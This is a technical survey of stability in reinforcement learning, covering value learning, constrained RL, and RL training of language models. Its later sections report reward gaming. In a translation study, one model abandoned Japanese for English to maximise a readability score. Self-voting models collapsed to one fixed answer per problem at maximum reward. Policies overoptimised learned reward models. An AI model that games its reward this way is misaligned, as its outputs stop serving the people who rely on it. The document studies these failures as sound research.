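Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a layer's outputs and divides by their standard deviation, separately for each input. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) argues that this normalisation can replace frozen targets. The paper's version also rescales the normalised vector so that its length is at most 1.

The argument is easiest to follow for the final layer, whose weights multiply the normalised features x. Let v be any change in these weights, and x′ the features of the next state. If no further non-linear function follows the normalisation, one transition contributes at most

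γ(v·x′)(v·x) − (v·x)² ≤ γ²(v·x′)²/4 ≤ (γ²/4)‖v‖²

to the growth of the error. The first inequality completes a square, and the second uses the limit on the length of x′. The bound holds for every pair of states, so it does not depend on how often the agent visits them. A penalty that shrinks the final weights at a rate slightly above γ²/4 therefore outweighs any off-policy growth in this layer. The contributions of the other layers vanish as the network becomes wider, apart from terms that a small further penalty controls.

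Limiting the length of the features does not by itself prevent divergence. If the features in the two-state example are 1/2 and 1 instead of 1 and 2, the average update with a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.9 is 0.75 + 0.05θ, so θ still diverges. A penalty of 0.2025θ, the limiting case of the bound, makes θ converge, but to value estimates of about 2.5 and 4.9, when both true values are 10.

Gallici and colleagues proved convergence for sufficiently wide networks with bounded weights and a fixed distribution of training data. On Baird's star, layer normalisation provided most of the stability, but they also used a small penalty. They needed no penalty in any other environment, so those results go beyond what the theorem guarantees.

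The parallelised Q-network (PQN) algorithm collects experience from many copies of the environment at once and uses neither frozen targets nor a large replay buffer. It reached human-level scores on 40 of 57 Atari games. It matched the median score of Rainbow, a more complex DQN variant, about 50 times faster, though it used somewhat more data. In Craftax, an open-ended survival game, it scored 16 per cent of the maximum, compared with 15.3 per cent for PPO. It also did well in several cooperative multi-agent games.

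Layer normalisation explains only part of PQN's performance. On ten Atari games, it improved scores significantly, but so did multi-step targets, which rely less on bootstrapping. Adding a large replay buffer to PQN gave the same final performance but took about six times as long.

### When normalisation helps

Gallici and colleagues found that batch normalisation, which rescales each unit using its mean and spread over a batch of inputs, often made PQN worse. Palenicek, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning*, traced this to which batches the mean and spread come from. Programs usually keep running averages from earlier batches and use them when the network is not being trained. In reinforcement learning, the network and its inputs keep changing, so these averages can be out of date.

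In C51, a DQN variant that learns the distribution of returns, batch normalisation with running averages reduced performance over training to 48 per cent of the unnormalised version's. Computing targets with statistics from the current batch raised it to 154 per cent. For PQN, Palenicek and colleagues also used current-batch statistics to choose actions. After 400 million frames on 26 games, with ten seeds each, the final human-normalised score was 4.59 with batch normalisation and 4.14 with layer normalisation. With a different loss function, both methods scored about 4.67.

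Normalising the critic has had mixed results on robot tasks. Bu and colleagues trained 32 further pairs of walker agents. The guard stopped 17 agents with plain critics and none with layer normalisation. In the 15 pairs where neither agent was stopped, the median return was 85 with normalisation and 252 without. This comparison is biased towards the plain critic because it leaves out the seeds on which that critic failed. *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that an unnormalised critic failed almost entirely on a peg-insertion task, while two kinds of normalisation worked well.

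*Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (2024) proposed a stronger form of normalisation that scales the critic's features to exactly unit length to limit value growth. *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found layer normalisation to be the most important design element in critics of the default size. In much larger critics, however, neither the architecture nor the training method alone prevented performance from degrading.

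New theory also covers networks that learn features. Agazzi and Lu had shown that very wide mean-field networks find the true values if they converge, but not that they do converge. In October 2026, *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD* (Settai, Kozuno and Ito) proved convergence for infinitely wide two-layer networks, after adding random noise to the weights and a penalty on their size. The noise and penalty pull the weights towards a unique solution for each frozen target. If this pull is stronger than the effect of the moving target, the distribution of the weights converges exponentially fast.

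The resulting answer is biased. If the network can represent the true values, the typical error is at most √(τK/(1 − γ)). Here τ is the strength of the noise, and K measures how much the weights needed for the true values differ from those that noise and penalty alone would produce. With γ = 0.99 and K = 1, the bound is 1 for τ = 0.01 and 10 for τ = 1. The theorem does not explain PQN's success, because PQN relies on normalisation rather than added noise.

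### A penalty that chases the policy

In constrained learning, the agent should earn as much reward as possible while keeping an expected cost J_C, such as the number of collisions, below a limit d. A common method trains the policy on the reward r − λc, where c is the cost of a step, and adjusts the penalty weight λ, called the Lagrange multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + K(J_C − d))

When the cost exceeds the limit, λ rises until the policy becomes more cautious. The cost then falls below the limit, λ falls, and the cost rises again. The reward therefore moves in response to the policy.

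The same cycle occurs in a two-player game where one player changes x to reduce the product xy and the other changes y to increase it. Here x stands for the excess cost and y for the multiplier's distance from its correct value. With step size η, the ordinary updates are x ← x − ηy and y ← y + ηx. The solution is (0, 0), but each step multiplies the distance from it by √(1 + η²), so x and y spiral outward. With smaller steps they still spiral outward, but more slowly.

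There are two ways to damp the cycle. A proportional term makes the penalty respond to the current excess cost as well as to past ones, so the first update becomes x ← x − η(y + βx). Optimistic updates replace each player's gradient with twice the current one minus the previous one. With η = 0.5 and β = 1, the values of (x, y) are:

| Step | Ordinary | Proportional term | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
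| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) |
| 2 | (0.75, 1) | (0, 0.75) | (0.5, 1) |
| 3 | (0.25, 1.38) | (−0.38, 0.75) | (−0.25, 1) |
| 4 | (−0.44, 1.5) | (−0.56, 0.56) | (−0.75, 0.5) |
| 8 | (−2.06, −1.31) | (0, −0.32) | (0.31, −0.25) |

### Experiments on damping

The proportional term comes from Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. They recognised the ordinary multiplier update as integral control, a method from engineering that reacts to the sum of past errors. Because the sum lags behind the error, the multiplier peaks a quarter of a cycle after the cost does. In the game, the mean dynamics with a proportional term are

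d²x/dt² + β dx/dt + x = 0

This equation describes a spring with friction β, which would oscillate forever without the friction. A third, derivative term raises the penalty while costs are increasing, and the three terms give PID control its name.

Stooke and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots that had to reach goals while avoiding hazards. With the ordinary multiplier, costs in most environments either oscillated or overshot the limit and settled slowly. Raising the multiplier's learning rate removed the oscillations but reduced returns, because the penalty jumped between extremes. Adding a proportional term damped most oscillations at moderate learning rates and kept returns relatively high. Earlier convergence proofs had relied on a multiplier that changes more slowly than the policy, but in these experiments slower multipliers produced larger and longer swings.

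Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *ReLOAD* that standard guarantees cover only the average of all policies during training, not the last one. This guarantee is hard to use with neural networks, because averaging a network's weights does not average its behaviour. Fixing the multiplier at its correct value does not solve the problem, because the best policy may have to randomise and a fixed reward cannot single out the right mixture.

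Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated walker to move while staying below a certain height. Learning looked smooth when averaged over several seeds, but in a single run the agent alternated between walking normally and lying on the ground. With their method, ReLOAD, which uses optimistic updates for both policy and multiplier, the agent learned to walk on its knees. On five control tasks chosen because standard agents oscillate on them, with eight seeds each, ReLOAD scored higher than the ordinary method, PID control and a fixed multiplier. They proved that the last policy converges for an idealised version that works directly with visit counts, but did not prove this for neural networks.

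They also showed that making only one player optimistic is not enough in general. In the game with two numbers, an optimistic multiplier acts like a proportional term with β close to η. This β only just cancels the outward drift, but Stooke and colleagues could choose a larger one.

In later experiments, PID control was sensitive to its settings. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026), the violation rate on one driving task rose from 51 to 99.8 per cent when the derivative setting fell from 1 to 0.001, but on another task a derivative setting of 1 gave the highest average cost. *LOCU* (2026) reports that with several constraints, only a narrow range of settings kept costs fairly steady near their limits.

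PID control also helps less when the problem changes over time. *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs* (2026) studies periodic changes that can amplify the multiplier's own oscillation. PID control removed most of this amplification but recovered only a fifth to a quarter of the lost performance, because the multiplier still followed the changes in the problem.

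According to *SPPID* (2026), it is unclear how to include the derivative term and still prove convergence. Other methods do guarantee that the last policy converges. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one that changes the objective by adding a bonus for randomness in the policy and a quadratic penalty on the multiplier.

### Curiosity bonuses

A curiosity bonus also changes during training, but it usually shrinks as the agent learns. A common version is 1/√n for the nth visit to a state. Suppose an estimate of this bonus starts at zero and moves a tenth of the way toward each new bonus. After five visits the estimate is 0.25, while the next bonus is 0.41. After 20 visits it is 0.27, while the next bonus is 0.22. The estimate is too low at first because it starts at zero, and too high later because it still includes earlier, larger bonuses.

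Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, add the statistics that determine an exploration bonus, such as visit counts, to the state. The bonus then becomes a fixed function of the enlarged state. Their method improved learning with bonuses based on exact counts, on approximate counts for large state sets, and on how evenly the agent visits states. The tests included tasks with rare rewards, 3D navigation and environments that change from run to run. The method also outperformed earlier attempts to stabilise such bonuses.

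The improvement may not come only from having a fixed bonus function. The agent can also use visit counts to track where it has been, which helps it explore even if the reward does not change. The usual convergence theorem does not apply to the enlarged problem either, because counts only increase and the agent never returns to the same enlarged state.

### Networks that stop adapting

Moving targets can also make a network gradually lose its ability to learn new tasks, an effect known as loss of plasticity. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an early version of work that Shibhansh Dohare and co-authors published in *Nature* in 2024, reports this effect in networks trained on a sequence of thousands of image-classification tasks. These tasks involve no exploration or bootstrapping, so neither can have caused the decline. As a remedy, the paper proposes continual backpropagation,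 which keeps resetting a few selected units to new random weights during training.

In reinforcement learning, this problem occurs alongside value growth, and researchers often treat the two as one. Many use dormant units, which hardly respond to any input, as a warning sign. Bu and colleagues found that the two can occur separately. On a running robot with 16 updates per step, more than three-quarters of the critic's units were dormant, yet its values stayed bounded and the agent's return kept rising for 60,000 steps. On the two tasks where the guard stopped only some runs, the share of dormant units after 15,000 steps was no better than chance at predicting which ones, while early value growth was a much better predictor.

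Dormant units may still be harmful. Bu and colleagues got higher returns on all six seeds they compared when they periodically reset the running robot's critic. One run that they continued to 200,000 steps ended below half its best return without triggering the guard. Normalisation may help with both problems. In C51, Palenicek and colleagues found the most dormant units without normalisation, fewer with layer normalisation, and fewer still with batch normalisation.

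### Reading a low score

In the Atari experiments of van Hasselt and colleagues, settings with value estimates above 100 tended to score poorly. But the best setting combined ten-step targets, a large network and uniform sampling with plain Q-learning, the rule that had the most soft divergence overall. Some runs with value estimates around 1,000 also scored reasonably well, probably because the errors mostly preserved the ranking of the actions.

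Ten-step targets could have raised scores for several reasons. They reduce bootstrapping, carry information about rewards back more quickly, and change the objective, because the ten rewards come from the agent's past behaviour and not from the best policy. The experiment changed all of these at once, so the higher scores do not show how much of the improvement came from stability.

An agent with stable estimates can still score badly because it never finds the rewards. On Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very rare rewards, the best Atari setting scored 0.0 per cent of human performance. Gallici and colleagues attributed PQN's weak results on such games to its simple random exploration. Clipping adds another difficulty, because the agents maximise clipped rewards while the published scores count the original points.

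The low returns of the walker with layer normalisation are ambiguous for similar reasons. The critic influences which actions the agent tries, so changing the critic also changes the data. Training both critics on the same recorded data would show whether the normalised one learns less from it or leads the agent to collect worse data.

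## Evidence from training language models

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. After training it to predict text, developers often improve its answers by reinforcement learning. The model reads a prompt, samples a whole answer and receives a score. For mathematics and code, a program can compute the score by comparing the final answer with a known solution or by running tests. For other tasks, people or another language model choose between pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. It usually gives each answer a number R and assumes that the first of two answers wins with probability

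1/(1 + e^(R₂ − R₁))

A lead of 1 therefore means a 73 per cent chance of winning.

### What the theory still covers

Since the score arrives at the end, the whole answer can count as a single action. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, give the basic policy gradient for this case:

∇J = E[(r(y) − r̄) ∇ log π(y)]

Here J is the average score, r(y) the score of answer y, r̄ the average score for the prompt, and π(y) the probability of the answer under the current model. Answers with above-average scores become more likely. The method does not bootstrap, because the formula contains no estimate of a next state's value. The contraction theorems for Q-learning and TD learning therefore do not apply, and the deadly triad cannot arise. PPO is a partial exception, because it usually trains a value network too. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO),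 now a common choice, replaces that network with the average score of several answers to the same prompt.

The general theory of stochastic gradients instead guarantees that the gradient of J approaches zero, without requiring the reward or the network to be linear. It assumes that the reward is a fixed function of prompt and answer, J is smooth, each update uses fresh answers from the current model, the noise is limited, and the step sizes satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions. But the gradient can also be zero at a poor policy, and in practice developers reuse answers, clip updates and keep the step size constant.

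One common departure from a fixed reward is harmless. Developers often subtract a penalty of β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) from the reward to keep the model close to its starting version π₀. The penalty changes as the policy changes, but its average is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model has moved from π₀, so J is still one fixed function of the weights. If the model could represent any policy, the best one would multiply each answer's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescale. With β = 0.5, a correct answer that starts at 20 per cent would end at 65 per cent.

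Training can go wrong in two ways that call for different remedies. The optimiser may fail to raise the reward, in which case the training reward falls or swings. It may also raise the reward steadily while the answers get worse, and detecting this requires an independent measure of quality.

### Two rewards, one signal

GRPO samples a group of answers to one prompt and gives each the advantage

A = (r − group mean)/group standard deviation

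When there are several rewards, developers usually add them up before computing advantages. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) showed the effect of this with two answers and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. Suppose the first reward is for a correct answer and the second is for the right format. The table gives the second answer's advantage. The first answer's advantage has the same size and the opposite sign.

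| First answer | Second answer | GRPO | No division by the spread | Each reward normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 0.71 | 1 | 1.41 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GRPO treats the first three cases alike, although in the second case the better answer gains both rewards. Liu and colleagues therefore normalise each reward within the group, add the results, and rescale the sums over the whole batch. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed normalising each reward separately, but without rescaling over the batch.

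Normalising each reward separately recovers less than Liu and colleagues suggest. In one of their examples, three answers score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. The normalised values are (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15). These sum to zero for each answer, so all three advantages are zero, although Liu and colleagues describe them as non-zero.

*BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captions, proves in general that adding rewards before normalising maps many reward combinations to the same signal. This is fine if the designer wants to maximise the sum, since answers with equal totals are then equally good. The distortion in the first three rows comes from the division. Without it, the average update points along the gradient of the summed reward. According to Liu and colleagues, the developers of DeepSeek-V3.2 dropped the division for a different reason, which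 was to reduce a bias between easy and hard questions.

### A scale that moves with the policy

The group's spread depends on the current policy, so dividing by it makes the effective reward change during training. For a single reward of 0 or 1, the consequences are easy to calculate. If the model succeeds with probability p, the standard deviation in a large group is √(p(1 − p)), and the average update is

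∇p/√(p(1 − p)) = ∇(2 arcsin √p)

This is still the gradient of a fixed objective, but that objective is a non-linear function of the success rate. When several such rewards are normalised separately, the update follows the gradient of the sum of these functions.

A reward with a 50 per cent success rate has a weight of 1/√0.25 = 2, and one with a 99 per cent success rate has a weight of about 10. A rule that the model follows 99 per cent of the time therefore counts about five times as much, per percentage point, as a task it solves half of the time. In groups of 16 answers, the ratio is only about 1.9, because all 16 answers follow the rule in 85 per cent of groups, and those groups contribute nothing.

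When GRPO sums several rewards without normalising each one separately, the reward with the larger spread dominates. Ichihara and colleagues proved that, for uncorrelated rewards and large groups, the correlation between one reward and the GRPO advantage is that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the sum. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. Normalising each reward separately makes both 0.71. A large spread can come from noise as well as from real differences in quality, and neither method can distinguish between them.

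In their translation experiment, three small models learned to translate English into readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Under GRPO, the Llama model's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example it gave up Japanese altogether and produced simple English, which scored 0.99 for readability. The optimiser worked as intended here, and the fault lay in the balance of the rewards. With separate normalisation, the scores were 0.69 and 0.66. A GPT-4o-mini judge, which played no part in training, compared each model with its untrained version:

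| Model | GRPO wins | GRPO without division wins | Separate normalisation wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | 66.0% | 68.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen | 53.0% | 69.6% | 88.8% |
| Llama | 35.6% | 42.6% | 68.8% |

### Tools, length limits and safety

Liu and colleagues first trained models to call software tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Over five runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO averaged 30.2 per cent accuracy, with 76.3 per cent of outputs in the right format. Their method averaged 32.8 per cent accuracy, with 80.7 per cent in the right format. When GRPO was run without dividing by the standard deviation, accuracy was 29.3 per cent and no output had the right format. Liu and colleagues attribute this to instability. The different scales of the two rewards may also be a cause, because the division enlarges small differences in the format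 reward when all answers in a group are equally correct.

In their mathematics experiment, one reward was for a correct answer and the other for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length reward was easier, and both methods nearly maximised it within about 100 updates while correctness dropped. With GRPO, the smallest model's correctness reward began to fall again after about 400 updates, and its longest answers grew longer. Since the reward itself was falling, this looks like a failure of optimisation. With separate normalisation, correctness kept improving. Results on AIME, a competition for strong school students, were:

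| Model and length reward | Accuracy before training | GRPO | Separate | Too long before training | GRPO | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, plain | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, plain | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, plain | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, only if correct | 55.4% | 53.3% | 57.7% | 85.6% | 29.2% | 12.3% |

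With the plain length reward, every model became less accurate on AIME than before training, whichever method Liu and colleagues used. Reducing its weight to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference. Giving the reward only for correct answers worked better (last row).

That conditional reward is a non-linear function of the two original rewards, but this causes no theoretical difficulty here because it is still a fixed score for a complete answer. Non-linear utilities break the Bellman recursion, but a one-step problem doesn't use it. Skalse and Abate's expressibility theorem concerns rankings by expected returns rather than scores for individual answers.

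An earlier study, *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (Williams, 2024), trained separate preference models for about a dozen principles, such as factuality and toxicity, then used PPO to maximise a combination of their scores. Williams tried several ways of combining the scores, including a weighted sum, the minimum, the median and a product. All of these methods beat a single preference model, but the differences between them were no larger than noise. They may have performed similarly partly because scores for some of the principles were strongly correlated.

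Normalising a reward, by any method, does not make it a firm limit. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains agents that act as caregivers, notes that safety is one of five normalised rewards in its version of the method by Liu and colleagues. A conversation that scores 8 for reaching its goal but violates a safety rule can therefore have a higher advantage than a safe one that scores 5.

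### Rewards from the model's own votes

When no answer key exists, the reward can be computed from a model's own answers. Shafayat and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model generate 32 answers to each problem, and rewarded those that matched the most common result. On two of three training sets, the model did about as well on new problems as one trained on the true answers. On the third, DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates at about 75 per cent of the final accuracy of the model trained on true answers, and then collapsed.

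The reward jumped to its maximum as accuracy fell. By then the model was writing almost random text followed by the same final answer to every problem. Any policy that always gives the same answer to a given problem earns the full reward, whether that answer is right or wrong, so the collapsed model had reached a maximum of its objective.

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tuned and compared five rewards based on votes or on the model's confidence to see whether better settings would help. Nearly all settings led to early gains and a later decline, and even the most stable ones collapsed after about 1,000 updates. The form of the decline depended on the reward. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, because each additional token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty led to repetition,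 because repeated text is easy to predict. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) similarly found that four confidence-based rewards helped at first in programming, but that longer training risked reinforcing wrong solutions.

He and colleagues also present a convergence theorem for voting. If the model fully maximised each round's reward, with a KL penalty towards the previous round's policy, the odds of the majority answer would grow by a factor of e^(1/β) per round. With β = 1, an answer that starts at 60 per cent would reach 80, 92 and then 97 per cent. Real training moves only part of the way in each round. The theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes and that its probability always rises, and concludes that the probability approaches 1. The second assumption is too weak to support this conclusion, because a probability can rise forever and still level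 off at 70 per cent. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) also concludes that the probability approaches 1, in its case for gradient ascent with a reward for the model's most likely answer.

Neither result explains why a model would give one answer to all problems, or why the size of the training set matters. He and colleagues found that training for 600 updates was stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that the votes soon become unanimous on a small set. All answers to a problem then get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and learning stops.

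### Why more problems can make voting unstable

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains the effect of size with a model of N yes-or-no problems. The model answers "yes" to problem i with probability pᵢ, whose log-odds are

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

The number uᵢ belongs to one problem, and v is a bias towards "yes" that all problems share. With votes among three answers, the average push on one problem is F(z) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1), which moves it towards its current majority. In the mean dynamics,

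dzᵢ/dt = (η/N) F(zᵢ) + ηλ² × average of F over all problems

where η is the step size. Each problem gets only 1/N of the training signal, but the shared bias gets all of it.

If half of the problems lean each way, the shared term is zero. A small accidental bias then grows as long as most problems are undecided, with p between 0.21 and 0.79, and shrinks once they are decided. Larger training sets take longer to leave this range, so the bias has more time to grow. Ding calculates that it grows by a total factor of

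e^(λ²NG), where G = ln(0.096/F(a))

and a is the initial size of the log-odds. With λ = 0.1 and problems that start at 62 per cent confidence, this factor is about 1.7 for 100 problems and 170 for 1,000. In simulations with these settings, half of the runs collapsed at about 536 problems. Problems that all started above 79 per cent confidence never collapsed.

This is reward feedback without any numerical explosion. The probabilities stay between 0 and 1, and the reward settles at its maximum.

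Ding then used voting to train a small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to compare sums of digits. A version whose design ruled out a shared bias never collapsed, and adding the bias back restored the collapse. Measurements taken on the network before it was trained by voting were less useful for prediction. The best predictor was right in 71 per cent of cases about whether most runs would collapse, no better than always predicting collapse. A bonus for keeping "yes" and "no" balanced stopped the network from giving one answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance because the answers began to follow another pattern unrelated to the task.

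### When wrong votes cancel out

The early gains occur even though many votes are wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by looking at whole batches instead of single problems. They found that less than 1 per cent of the change in a model's output on a problem comes from that problem's own gradient, and the rest comes from the other problems in the batch. A wrong vote therefore does little damage unless many wrong votes push the model in the same direction.

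If random errors flip each reward of 0 or 1 with probability ε, the expected reward becomes ε + (1 − 2ε)r, where r is the true reward. Subtracting the group mean removes the constant ε, so a 20 per cent flip rate shrinks the average update to 60 per cent of its size but leaves its direction unchanged. This argument assumes that the update is linear in the reward.

Wilson and colleagues confirmed this on real gradients. They measured the cosine between the expected updates under a faulty reward and the true one, where 1 means the same direction. When they flipped 20 per cent of rewards at random, the estimate was 1.01. When they instead chose which rewards to flip by answer length, it was 0.29 at 20 per cent and −0.13 at 30 per cent. With majority votes as the reward, it was 1 within the margin of error on all five models they tested.

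Although the updates were similar, the results differed. Before training, the majority of one model's 64 answers was right on 74.7 per cent of a set of test problems. After 20 updates, this rose to 77.2 per cent when the model was trained on votes and 84.5 per cent when it was trained on true rewards. The errors of successive updates also accumulated slightly faster than independent errors would. In Ding's model, collapse begins when errors acquire a shared direction. These runs do not contradict the later collapse of Shafayat and colleagues' model, because they covered only about 5,000 problems and that model had seen 6,400 or more when its accuracy peaked.

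### Ways to avoid collapse

Shafayat and colleagues found that they could use a small set of problems with known answers, 1 per cent of the training data, to stop training near the peak. Training on the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse. They also labelled the problems once, using votes from the original model, and kept those labels fixed, which made training stable and gave similar accuracy. Fixed labels remove the feedback, so the reward is again a fixed function, though it is sometimes wrong.

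Wilson and colleagues advise against using labels from the original model. They found that these labels were nearly as accurate as current votes but delivered far less of the true update. This is compatible with the other study's finding, which concerns stability over a long run rather than the strength of the signal at a given moment. The two findings also come from different models, and neither study shows which choice is better in general.

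*Co-rewarding* (2025) labels each question using answers to a rephrased version of it. On three models, these labels stayed about as accurate throughout training, while labels from ordinary voting became much less accurate. The starting model also matters. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that self-generated rewards improved Qwen models on mathematics and science but not Llama models, whose training rewards levelled off early. A Llama model also benefited after first learning from written-out reasoning, and further training on mathematical text strengthened the effect.

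He and colleagues see more promise in tasks where checking is easier than solving. They had models combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target value, then check their own expressions. The checks became less accurate after about 200 updates but recovered, and the models kept improving. A version that already followed instructions well rose from just over 60 per cent to more than 80. A less prepared version learned with only one of two checking prompts, so the method still depends on how well the model can check.

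### Retraining the reward model

A learned reward model is fixed while the policy trains, but it is accurate only for answers like those in its training data. In 2022, Leo Gao and co-authors studied this by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and training smaller reward models on its choices. As *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) recounts, optimising a small model's score almost always raised that score, but the gold score rose only up to a point. Larger reward models and more data reduced this over-optimisation without removing it.

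Developers therefore often collect new comparisons of the policy's latest answers, retrain the reward model and train the policy again. This cycle resembles retraining in performative reinforcement learning, except that each round also corrects the reward where the policy has exploited it. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model, using eight random seeds for most settings.

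In the first round, the gold score became negative once the policy reached a KL divergence of about 200 from its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at large divergences. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained under every design. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Averaging the reward models from different rounds came close with the larger of two reward-model sizes, but not with the smaller.

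The policy's starting point in each round also mattered. Restarting from the original model was most reliable, although it discards what the policy has learned. Policies that continued from the previous round often could not recover from earlier over-optimisation, even with a better reward model. Their answers had become less varied, so further training had less to select from. Policies that started from a mixture of the old and new weights improved steadily on average, but the runs that had over-optimised most did not recover.
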